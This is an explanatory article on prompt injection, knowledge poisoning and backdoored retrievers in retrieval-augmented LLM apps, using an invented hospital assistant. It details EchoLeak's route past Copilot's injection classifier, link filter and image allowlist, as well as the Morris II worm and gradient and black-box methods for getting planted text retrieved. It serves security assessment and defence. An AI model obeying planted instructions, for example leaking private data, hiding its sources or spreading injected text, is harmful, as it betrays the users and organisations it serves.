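# Prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning through the retriever in LLM applications

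## How a retrieval-augmented application turns stored text into model input

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a query by fetching stored passages and giving them to a language model together with the query. On its own, a model can draw only on what training left in its parameters, which doesn't include last month's trial results or a company's internal files. RAG supplies this information when the query arrives. Chatbots with web search, coding assistants that look up documentation and office assistants that search a company's email all work this way. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which paired a text generator with a searchable copy of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the copy with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining. This is the design's main attraction, but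 it also creates a security problem, because a person who can change the stored text, or change which parts of it the system fetches, can change the answers too.

The running example is an invented hospital records assistant. Doctors and nurses ask it about patients, drugs and ward procedures, and patients can ask it questions through a portal. It searches a document store of treatment guidelines, referral letters and discharge summaries. It also keeps a memory, shared by all its users, of past questions and how it handled them, and it has an email tool that can read the ward's inbox and send messages. Its parts have real counterparts. *EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that answers clinicians' questions by writing and running code against hospital databases, and that saves its successful cases for later use.

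### From document to prompt

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The operator gathers the raw content, and software splits it into chunks, passages short enough to retrieve one at a time. Lewis and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, producing 21 million of them. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the text, so that closeness between vectors can serve as a proxy for similarity in meaning. An index stores the vectors and makes them quick to search. In the hospital example, a long guideline becomes dozens of chunks, and the system ranks each one separately from the document it came from.

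When a query arrives, the retriever takes over. This is the component that scores stored passages against the query and returns the best few. It embeds the query, with the same embedding model or a matching one, and compares the result with the stored vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions and keeps it between −1 and 1. Some retrievers, including that of Lewis and colleagues, use only the numerator. In either case, the retriever then applies the top-k rule, returning the k highest-scoring passages, which are the only ones passed to the model.

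Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to illustrate the rule. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a blood thinner a patient should take after discharge. The query's embedding is (4, 3), the store holds three passages, and k is 2.

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity | In the top 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dosing guideline | (3, 4) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 | Yes |
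| B. The patient's discharge summary | (5, 0) | 20 / (5 × 5) | 0.80 | Yes |
| C. Visiting hours | (0, 5) | 15 / (5 × 5) | 0.60 | No |

The model receives A and B. Now someone adds a fourth passage with the embedding (5, 12). Its similarity to the query is 56 / (5 × 13), or about 0.86, so it takes second place and the discharge summary drops out. The new passage only had to score above 0.80, the lower of the previous top two scores, and whoever added it did not change A, B or C. The score measures only how close the meanings are, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it. An outsider who cannot see the store does not know what score a planted passage must exceed, which is one reason why getting it to rank highly takes some skill.

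Some systems add a reranking step, in which a second, slower model reads each candidate passage alongside the query and reorders the list. Software then pastes the remaining passages into the prompt with the user's query and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the model writes its answer. Lewis and colleagues joined the query and the retrieved text end to end. Today's prompts usually have headings that label each part, but the model receives those headings as text too. David C's note for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns that current language models enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt.

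Here, "store" means everything the retriever can search, including documents, emails, web pages, past conversations and the agent's own memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it about as broadly and sorts 64 papers on attacks by the point in the pipeline where the attacker first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker puts text into the store before any retrieval. In only five does the attacker tamper with the retrieval step itself, and in most of the rest the attacker tries to extract private content. These counts show what researchers have studied and are weak evidence of how often real attackers use each route.

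### The agent loop and the memory bank

The pipeline described so far runs once, with one search and one answer. In agentic RAG, the model decides over several steps what to search for and what to do next. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a loop in which the model repeatedly chooses to search, reason, use a tool, or stop. The result of each action goes into the working memory, the running record of the task, and the model makes its next choice with the whole record as input. The loop ends when the model chooses to stop or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The planning stage, in which the agent decides its next steps, searches or tool calls, therefore happens repeatedly in such a loop.

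Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant to tell a patient's family physician about a change of medication. The assistant searches for the discharge summary and finds the physician's name there. It uses the name to search for an address, drafts a message and calls the email tool. Both the second search and the recipient of the email depended on what the first search returned. A bad passage retrieved at the first step of a loop like this stays in the working memory and can affect every later choice, including the choice of tool, whereas in a one-shot system it affects one answer. Shi and colleagues built a system with a loop of this kind, in which the model writes its plan as a program, a separate component runs it, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt.

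Agents increasingly also have a memory bank, a stored record of past queries, reasoning and outputs that they retrieve as examples or context for later queries. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes memory as becoming a default part of deployed agents. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which each record pairs a past query with the reasoning steps the agent produced for it. When a new query arrives, the retriever finds the k records with the most similar queries, and the prompt presents them as worked examples before the new query. They are included because the model tends to follow their pattern. After the task, the user's feedback helps determine whether the new query and its reasoning are added to the bank. Similarity can also be measured without embeddings. Shi and colleagues compare questions by edit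 distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and likewise retrieve the top k.

A memory bank differs from a document store mainly in who writes it. People and feeds fill a document store, while the agent fills its memory bank with what users typed and how it responded. If all users share one bank, a question from a patient at the portal on Monday can reappear as a worked example in a doctor's session on Thursday. Dong and colleagues assume a shared bank and argue that it is common, because an agent needs many records from varied uses to learn much from them. Sharing gives an opening to the query-only attacker, who can send queries and read the outputs as an ordinary user but cannot edit the store, the retriever or the model. If each user had a separate bank, the attacker would first have to get into somebody else's account.

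Some agents load their memory directly instead of searching it. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps notes about its user in plain text files and loads the core ones at the start of every session. Text in the core files therefore reaches the model without having to rank in the top k.

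### Poisoning, injection and jailbreaking

An attacker who can add text to the store can use it in two main ways. One is knowledge poisoning, which means planting false claims so that the model repeats them. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, did this openly in early 2026 by publishing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at competitive hot-dog eating, based on a contest he had made up. The page contained the false claim but no instructions to the model. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim as fact, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

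Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that the model will later read, so that it acts on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* summarizes October 2026 research by the email-security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for any AI summarizing the inbox. The AI was to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then have wired money to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single incoming email cause a leak of internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public, and no attacker is known to have used it.

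In the hospital, a forged guideline that gives too high a maximum dose would be knowledge poisoning. This attack works if the model treats its sources as accurate, so it can do harm even in a system with no tools. A referral letter with a line instructing the assistant to email the patient's file to an outside address would be indirect prompt injection, which becomes more dangerous with each tool the developer connects.

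Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) set out the indirect route in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application which reads web pages and emails also takes in text that strangers have written, and they argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They demonstrated the consequences on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. The attacker's text could be placed on a web page for a search to find, sent by email, or copied and pasted by a victim who doesn't notice what it contains.

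Both attacks are often confused with jailbreaking. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack by the system's primary user a direct prompting attack, and a jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. A patient who coaxes the hospital assistant into writing something it should refuse has jailbroken their own session. The output may be embarrassing or harmful, but the jailbreak doesn't change the answers a doctor gets in the next session.

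NIST also classifies attackers by what they control. It associates direct attacks with query access, the ability to send prompts, and indirect attacks with resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will take in. This pairing doesn't hold when users share a memory bank, because a user with only query access can cause the agent to record text that other people's sessions will retrieve. It is therefore safer to classify an attack by whose session the text ends up in than by how the attacker delivered it. Xu and colleagues draw a compatible boundary, excluding jailbreaks that stay within the user's prompt and including attacks that work through stored content, such as memory.

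### The two conditions for success

Planted text has an effect through a retriever only if the retriever returns it for the victim's query and the model then repeats its claim or acts on its instruction. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) formalized these two conditions for false claims in *PoisonedRAG*. Given a target question Q and a false answer R, a planted text P must be among the top-k passages retrieved for Q, and the model must answer R when it reads P as context for Q. They simplify the second condition by testing it with P as the only context. In use, P will appear among legitimate passages that may contradict it, but they reason that a text that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed alongside other passages.

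The two conditions, retrieval and adoption, can conflict. A passage that only repeats the nurse's question would score very well in retrieval but add no information, while one that states only the false dose might persuade the model but never be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build a planted text from two parts, a retrieval part that gets the text retrieved and a payload that contains the false claim or instruction. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for planted instructions. For a single planted text, the chance of success is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance of adoption once retrieved. If the retriever returns the text for half of the target queries and the model adopts it in 40% of those cases, the attack works on 20% of the target queries.

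Planted text may not be retrieved, and the model may not adopt it when it is. Chang and colleagues put planted instructions into 11 standard search collections without adding text to help them get retrieved, and natural queries never brought them up. This makes sense because an instruction to send files somewhere has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so honest documents on the subject will score higher. Even when planted text is retrieved, the model may instead answer from what it learned in training. Even the early system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly in one test set when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

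A follow-up to Germain's experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two failures apart from the answer alone. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that put her in first place, but the AI she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He guesses that his claim appeared on more pages by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. The search may never have returned her page, or it may have returned it and the model used the better-supported story instead.

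Chang and colleagues complain that much earlier research on indirect prompt injection skipped the first condition, retrieval. In one typical set-up, the planted email is the latest in the inbox and the user asks the assistant to deal with the latest email, so retrieval is certain. For the hospital, such a test would measure what the assistant does with a malicious referral letter once the letter is in the prompt, but not how often a doctor's ordinary question would retrieve it.

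## Listing the routes by which outsiders' text enters the store

An assessment should start by listing the ways text gets into the store. For each source the retriever searches, the assessor records who can add text, who can retrieve that text, and what the model can do after reading it. The assessor can do this by checking the system's settings and talking to the people who run each source, without any attack tools.

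### The inventory for the hospital assistant

The table below assumes that in a patient's portal session the assistant can only answer questions, while in a staff session it can also open patient records and use the email tool.

| Source | Who can add text | Who can retrieve it | What the model can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment guidelines | The guidelines committee, and the outside bodies whose documents it uploads | Staff and patients | State doses and procedures; in staff sessions, open records and send email |
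| Referral letters | Outside practices, and anyone who can pass a letter off as theirs | Staff | Summarize the case, open other records, send email |
| Discharge summaries | Ward staff, who may paste in outside reports and patients' own words | Staff, and each patient for their own | Answer questions; in staff sessions, write to outside doctors |
| Ward inbox | Anyone who has the address | Ward staff | Summarize, reply, forward, open records |
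| Shared memory | Anyone who can ask a question, including patients | Every user | Copy the recorded steps, including searches and, in staff sessions, tool calls |

Entries under "who can add text" should name the people who write the text, who are often not the people who upload it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and identifies who put them there. The site's own operator was responsible for 80.6%. Another 17.6% were in material that the site hosted for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments. An inventory that lists a website as one trusted source leaves out those other writers. Someone who reads the page before adding it can also miss planted instructions, because about 70% of them were in parts of the page that a browser does not display,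 such as metadata and comments in the code. A pharmacist checking a guideline on screen would not see them, but the software that extracts the guideline's text might pick them up.

The assessor should also note whether text has to rank in the top k to reach the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of prompt-injection cases, divides persistent planted text into text that works only when retrieved and text that doesn't depend on retrieval. A memory file that an agent loads at the start of every session belongs in the inventory even though the agent doesn't search for it.

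The software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns of a "lethal trifecta" that is a useful check for the last column: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Staff sessions at the hospital have all three whenever the retriever returns a referral letter, an email or a memory record that an outsider wrote, so those rows deserve testing first. The guidelines row also needs attention, because a false dose can hurt a patient even in a session without tools.

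### Four levels of attacker access

The inventory shows what each kind of attacker could reach. An attacker who can only submit queries, such as a patient using the portal, has the least access. A contributor can publish a web page that the system will index, or send an email or a letter, but cannot see or change anyone else's text. Someone who can edit the store, such as an employee or the holder of a stolen staff account, can also alter or delete legitimate passages, including those that would contradict a false claim. The last kind of attacker supplies the retriever and may have no access to the store.

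Research papers often describe the attacker in terms that do not fit these levels neatly. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists PoisonedRAG as needing write access to the store and five planted passages for each target question. An attacker could plant five passages in the ward inbox by sending five emails, which any contributor can do, but would have to get five documents past a committee to plant them in the guidelines. A reported success rate therefore has to be interpreted in relation to a particular row of the inventory.

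*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) considers stores that outsiders cannot write to, such as a curated collection of scientific papers. Developers commonly download a ready-made retriever because training one is expensive. In this scenario, the attacker publishes a retriever with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger in the user's question switches on. The developer then uses it to index a store that contains no text planted by the attacker. The backdoor can push supporting evidence out of the results, keep one existing document in them round after round, or keep an agent searching so that it wastes time and money. At the hospital, the existing document might be an outdated guideline that the committee had kept for reference.

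Tests of the evidence-suppressing version used two retrievers and 1,000 questions from each of two standard question sets. On questions without the trigger, the backdoor changed F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by at most 1.92 points. With the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Some triggers were ordinary English words, so users could set off the backdoor without knowing. Ordinary quality testing would probably miss it, and specialist detection is also fallible. After the attackers' concealment step, one well-known detector's score for separating triggered questions from clean ones fell from 46.53 to 29.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect. The inventory should therefore have an entry for the retriever, recording who trained it, who modified it later and where the operator got the file.

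### What a query can do

An attacker can use queries in several ways, so a claim that a system "resists query-only attackers" means little unless the tester says which of those ways the test covered.

Some queries get stored, as in the attack by Dong and colleagues on an agent's shared memory.

Other queries probe the store, letting the attacker learn about its contents from the answers without changing anything. In one attack that Xu and colleagues review, the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on whether a particular document is present. A portal user could try this to find out whether the hospital holds a discharge summary for a neighbor. In another, the attacker follows the connections between records from one query to the next to recover as much of an unknown store as possible. Probing can also help prepare a different attack, because a contributor who has planted a text can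 ask the target question and see whether the answer changes.

Altering a query can change what the retriever returns even if the store stays the same, because moving the query's embedding changes the ranking. In the earlier example, the nurse's question had the embedding (4, 3), and the retriever returned the dosing guideline and the patient's discharge summary. Suppose added words move the query to (3, 4). The guideline now scores 1.00, the visiting hours 0.80 and the discharge summary 0.60, so the visiting hours replace the discharge summary. The survey describes one such attack, GGPP, which appends computed tokens (words or fragments of words) to a known question so that the retriever fetches a false document. On its own, such an attack affects only the session in which someone submits the altered query, so an attacker who wants to harm a doctor has to get the doctor to submit it, for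 example through a prepared link.

### Where researchers have looked

Xu and colleagues covered work published between May 2020 and April 2026. They began with 17,256 database records, used a language model for much of the screening, and ended with 135 papers. Of these, 15 mainly evaluate systems, and the table shows where the attacks and defenses in the other 120 first act.

| Where it acts | Attack papers | Defense papers |
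|---|---|---|
| On the store's contents, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| On retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| On retrieved text, once it is in the context | 1 | 21 |
| On access to private content | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

This table has no row for attackers who only send queries. The 42 include the attack by Dong and colleagues because its text ends up in the store. Most of the 16 are probing attacks. Of the five attacks on retrieval, three alter queries and two tamper with the retriever.

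Despite the large gap in the first row, more than four papers address poisoning, because many of the defenses in the next two rows try to filter out poisoned passages or limit their influence after they have entered the store. But little of the work counted here tries to keep the text out. Of the four defenses on the store's contents, two deal with admission or provenance (a record of who wrote a text, by what route it arrived and when), and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. The boundaries between rows are also debatable. The single attack listed under retrieved text, by Greshake and colleagues, could also belong in the first row, because its attacker plants text before anyone retrieves it.

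Attack and defense papers also differ in what the attacker has to know. In 31 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker targets future questions not fixed in advance or tries to extract unknown content. Only two of the 56 defenses address that situation, and both protect private content. A hospital, for example, cannot list every question its doctors will ask, so a defense tested on a fixed list of known targets has passed an easier test than it will face in use.

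### EchoLeak

A quick look at the inventory can miss that outsiders can add text to a store that only employees can search. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let one email leak internal data. Only an organization's employees could use Copilot, but it searched their mailboxes along with their files, internal sites and chats, so anyone who could email an employee could add text to its store. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, follows the attack from the inbox to the leak.

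Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by wording their email as if the instructions were for the employee, without mentioning AI. They also needed the system to retrieve the email. A short email has a single embedding, which is close to those of only a few possible questions, so they wrote a very long one that they expected the system to split into chunks. Each part opened with a heading on a different office subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. An employee's question only had to come close to one of these parts for the system to retrieve the instructions.

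They had considered a subtler method, varying the spelling of one passage. With an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a passage and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, although they expected a language model to understand both. But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not calculate the copies' embeddings. The plain headings were enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in answer to questions on various subjects. The method worked in the demonstration, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often it would work.

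Retrieval put the email in the same context as the company's own information. The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive item in that context and write it into the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so requesting this one would send the secret to the attacker's server as part of the address. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the researchers sent the secret through it. The email also told the model not to mention it, so that the answer would not list it as a source.

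The attack did not need a tool for sending messages, because displaying the answer was enough. A portal that can "only answer questions" may therefore still leak data, so the last column of the hospital's inventory should also cover what the screen does with an answer, including whether it loads images or opens links.

Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public entry, CVE-2025-32711, followed on June 11. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's record in the GCVE vulnerability database marks the affected product as a hosted service, so the company could repair it on its own servers. Microsoft said customers did not need to do anything, according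 to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

### GeminiJack and Morris II

The security company Noma found a similar weakness, which it named GeminiJack, in two Google business products, the assistant Gemini Enterprise and the search platform Vertex AI Search. Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, on the day it discovered it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. An attacker could put instructions in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and an employee's routine search would trigger them, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Calendar invitations are easy to leave off an inventory because few people think of them as documents.

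The OECD's incident monitor classes GeminiJack as a hazard rather than an incident because Google fixed it before any known harm (*Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data*, 2025). In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that the wider problem, indirect prompt injection, is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

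In both product cases, one planted text leaks data from the organization that receives it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested whether such a text could also spread. They named their demonstration Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm, an early program that copied itself across the internet. The attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant stores and later retrieves while drafting another message. Following the planted instructions, the model copies them into the draft, along with private details from the other retrieved emails. When the user sends the draft, the new recipient's assistant stores the instructions too. The aim is to embarrass people rather than steal from them, since the private details go to the user's correspondents and not to the attacker.

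The researchers built an email assistant and filled it with 100 real emails for each of 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. With 20 emails in the context, retrieval, copying and leaking all succeeded in about 20% of cases when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft. But each mailbox held only 101 emails, including the planted one, so the assistant read about a fifth of the mailbox every time. In a mailbox of thousands, the planted email would have to outrank far more emails to be among the 20 retrieved. The main model tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

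Cohen and colleagues ran their experiment only in the laboratory, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as proof of feasibility, not as a worm observed on public email. The paper also explains that "zero-click", a term writers apply to all three attacks, means the victim need not open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still index, retrieve and process the text, and a tester can look for a control at each step.

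### What attackers have done so far

Researchers developed the EchoLeak, GeminiJack and Morris II attacks. Evidence of what other people do comes mainly from the public web, where planted instructions are now easy to find. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 of them on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in their main source, a public archive of web pages. Many were defensive. Across all their sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations.

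They also ran 5,200 trials with 13 models to test whether the instructions worked. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A RAG system that strips pages to plain text before chunking them therefore loses some protection.

A Google study published in April 2026 searched the same archive and found mostly pranks, advice to AI summarizers and attempts by businesses to promote themselves. The few attempts to steal data were crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a small base. In the same week as Google's study, the security company Forcepoint reported ten live examples. One gave a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full instructions for an agent able to make payments (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover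 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*). Neither company saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint suspected organized tooling because the same templates appeared on several domains (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, 2026).

Reports from later in 2026 point to more deliberate use of the technique. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. An established company, Alibaba Cloud, had also been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It did so as part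 of its measures against abuse and said it would stop, according to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026).

The two large web searches counted planted texts, not victims, and probably undercounted the texts. Both began by looking for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded for a human reader. They also covered only public pages, whereas the most exposed rows in the hospital's inventory are referral letters, the ward inbox and the shared memory. There is some evidence for the inbox route, since Infosecurity Magazine reported that Barracuda researchers found hidden instructions in real phishing emails. A web crawl cannot show how often anyone tries to plant text through referral letters or the shared memory.

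## Testing whether planted text will be retrieved

If the inventory includes a source that outsiders can write to, a tester can measure how often text planted there would reach the model. The retriever only compares embeddings, so a harmless sentence of similar length and subject is a reasonable substitute for a dangerous payload.

### The retrieval condition

Let q be the query, r the retrieval part of a planted text and p its payload. The embedding model E converts the query and the joined text r + p into vectors. Let s_k(q) be the similarity between the query and the k-th best clean passage, meaning one that the attacker did not plant. The planted text enters the top k when

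sim(E(q), E(r + p)) > s_k(q)

In the earlier blood-thinner example, k was 2 and the second-best clean passage scored 0.80, so a new passage scoring 0.86 was retrieved. An attacker who plants several texts needs only the highest-scoring one to meet the condition.

The attacker controls the left side but usually doesn't know the threshold on the right. Chang and colleagues show that finding wording guaranteed to exceed an unknown threshold is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method. In practice, attackers therefore make the left side as large as they can within a length limit.

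Because the embedding covers the whole text, the payload can lower the text's retrieval score. Qian (2026) tested this in *SilentRetrieval* by taking the top-ranked passage for each of 3,452 questions, adjusting it to about 100 tokens and adding one sentence containing a false answer. The altered passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of the questions. When Qian first reworded the passage to match the question more closely, the figure was 84.6%.

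These percentages are recall@k, the share of target queries for which a planted text is among the top k results. Other names for this measure are hit rate, target exposure and retrieval success rate. In ordinary search research, "recall" means the share of relevant documents that a search finds, so a tester comparing papers should check which measure each table reports.

### Repeating the expected query

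The easiest way for an attacker to get planted text retrieved is to guess what the victim will ask and copy that question into the text. This requires no access to the retriever.

How often planted text is retrieved varies widely. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested planted text on nine embedding models with questions from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. One planted text reached the top ten for between 31% and 96% of the questions, depending on the model. Chang and colleagues found a recall@5 of only about 20% on ArguAna, where the queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five texts per query in two small scientific collections. With a modern embedding model, BGE-small, at least one planted text reached the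 top ten for every query. Adding an unrelated payload lowered this only to 98.8% in one collection and left it at 100% in the other.

Extra copies of a planted text do harm mostly by crowding out genuine evidence that could contradict it, rather than by helping it get retrieved. In one of the collections, SciFact, Sung and colleagues found that a single copy reached the top ten for every query under a retriever that combined keyword and meaning scores. Before the attack, 66.3% of the queries had at least one relevant document in the top ten. One copy reduced this to 64.7%, and five copies reduced it to 54.7%.

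The attacker doesn't need to know a query's exact wording. Sung and colleagues took 162 longer SciFact queries and gave the attacker a few words chosen at random from each, excluding common words such as "the". With two words, about 20% of those left in each query, the planted texts reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, about 40%, they did so for 89.5%. Both tests used five planted texts and the combined retriever. In the hospital, the name of a blood thinner plus "dose" and "discharge" might be enough, and anyone familiar with the wards' work could guess those words.

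Repeating the expected question in the planted text works less well if the application rewrites the question before searching, as agents often do. It works well in a shared memory bank that stores users' questions. An attacker who can only send queries can ask something close to what the victim will ask, and once stored, that question serves as the text that gets the entry retrieved.

### Gradient-guided word substitution

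An attacker with white-box access to the embedding model can do much better than repeating the question. The attacker puts arbitrary filler text next to the payload and, for each position in the filler, computes a gradient to estimate how replacing the token there would change the similarity score. Because these estimates are approximate, the attacker uses them only to shortlist replacements, then scores each one exactly and keeps the best. Repeating this many times produces a string that usually reads as nonsense but has an embedding very close to the query's.

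Ben-Tov and Sharif's version, GASLITE, averages the gradient over many slightly different strings and changes several tokens per round. It also rejects any string that would split into different tokens once written out as text, because an attacker publishes text and the retriever divides it into tokens again. An earlier gradient method lacked this check, and on some models it did worse than repeating the question. With 100 tokens of filler, GASLITE put the planted text in first place for all 50 test questions on all nine models, while the payload alone never reached the top ten.

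White-box access can be easy to get because many applications use embedding models that anyone can download. One of the nine, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads by early 2025 and is the default in Open WebUI, a popular chat application. An attacker who knows or guesses which model an application uses can prepare the text on their own computer.

Retrievers that use the dot product tend to be easier targets because the dot product, unlike cosine similarity, grows with a vector's length. The nurse's query, (4, 3), has a dot product of 24 with the dosing guideline, (3, 4), and 15 with the visiting hours, (0, 5). If someone could word the visiting hours so that their embedding became (0, 50), the dot product would rise to 150 and the visiting hours would rank first, although their cosine similarity to the query would still be 0.60. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE exploits this by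 producing unusually long vectors. Contriever, a dot-product model that researchers often use in attack papers, was exceptionally vulnerable. A high success rate against Contriever is therefore weak evidence about an application that uses a different retriever.

### Black-box search with an embedding service

Many companies pay to use an embedding model from a provider such as OpenAI, which doesn't release the model's internals. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need them. Anyone can pay to send text to the same service, and the vectors it returns are enough to score how closely a candidate text matches an expected query.

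The attack adapts the cross-entropy method, an established way to search by repeated sampling. At the start, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at each of ten positions. The attacker draws 5,000 random strings, puts each in front of the payload and scores the results. The attacker then keeps the best fifth and counts how often each token appears at each position. Tokens that appear often at a position become more likely there in the next draw. Suppose a token has a 10% chance of appearing in the third position, and 30% of the best strings have it there. Its new chance is a weighted average, 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30%, or 21%. After 30 rounds, most of the probability is on tokens that score well.

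Chang and colleagues prove that this method gets close to the best possible string if each token adds to the score independently of the others. Real embedding models do not quite meet that condition, but many are fairly insensitive to word order, which may be why the method does well in practice.

Their main test used the same 11 collections in which natural queries had never retrieved planted instructions that lacked a retrieval part. The collections range from 26,000 scientific abstracts to the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one text and checked whether it reached the top five results (recall@5). The payload was an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question. With five to ten optimized tokens, recall@5 was nearly perfect on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, but about 15 tokens typically brought recall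 above 80%.

A search takes up to 150,000 requests to the embedding service. That costs $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's small model or a comparable one from Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba Cloud's service, the most expensive tested. With a downloaded model, the search takes two to eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Cost is unlikely to deter anyone targeting a particular question.

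Chang and colleagues tested all 11 collections with a single embedding model and compared the eight models on only one collection, FiQA, which consists of questions about finance. They describe the FiQA results as near-perfect for all eight models, although the figure for OpenAI's model was 80% in a follow-up test on the same collection. Results may differ for other pairings of model and collection.

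### Competition from clean passages

Chang and colleagues found no relation between the size of a collection and its resistance to attack. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was as easy a target as NFCorpus, with 36,000, while the fairly small ArguAna was hard. The score to beat, s_k(q), did matter. On NFCorpus, the fifth-best clean passage's similarity to the query averaged about 0.64, and every attack succeeded. On MS MARCO, that similarity averaged about 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed.

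For example, suppose an attacker's best wording reaches a similarity of 0.78 for each of two questions. The fifth-place scores below come from MS MARCO, and the others are invented.

| Clean passage | Similarity to question A | Similarity to question B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Fourth | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Fifth | 0.75 | 0.82 |

For question A, the planted text takes fourth place, displacing the passage that scored 0.75. For question B, it scores 0.04 too low to be retrieved. The outcome also depends on k, the number of passages the application passes to the model. With k = 3, the planted text would have to beat 0.79 for question A, and it would fail there too.

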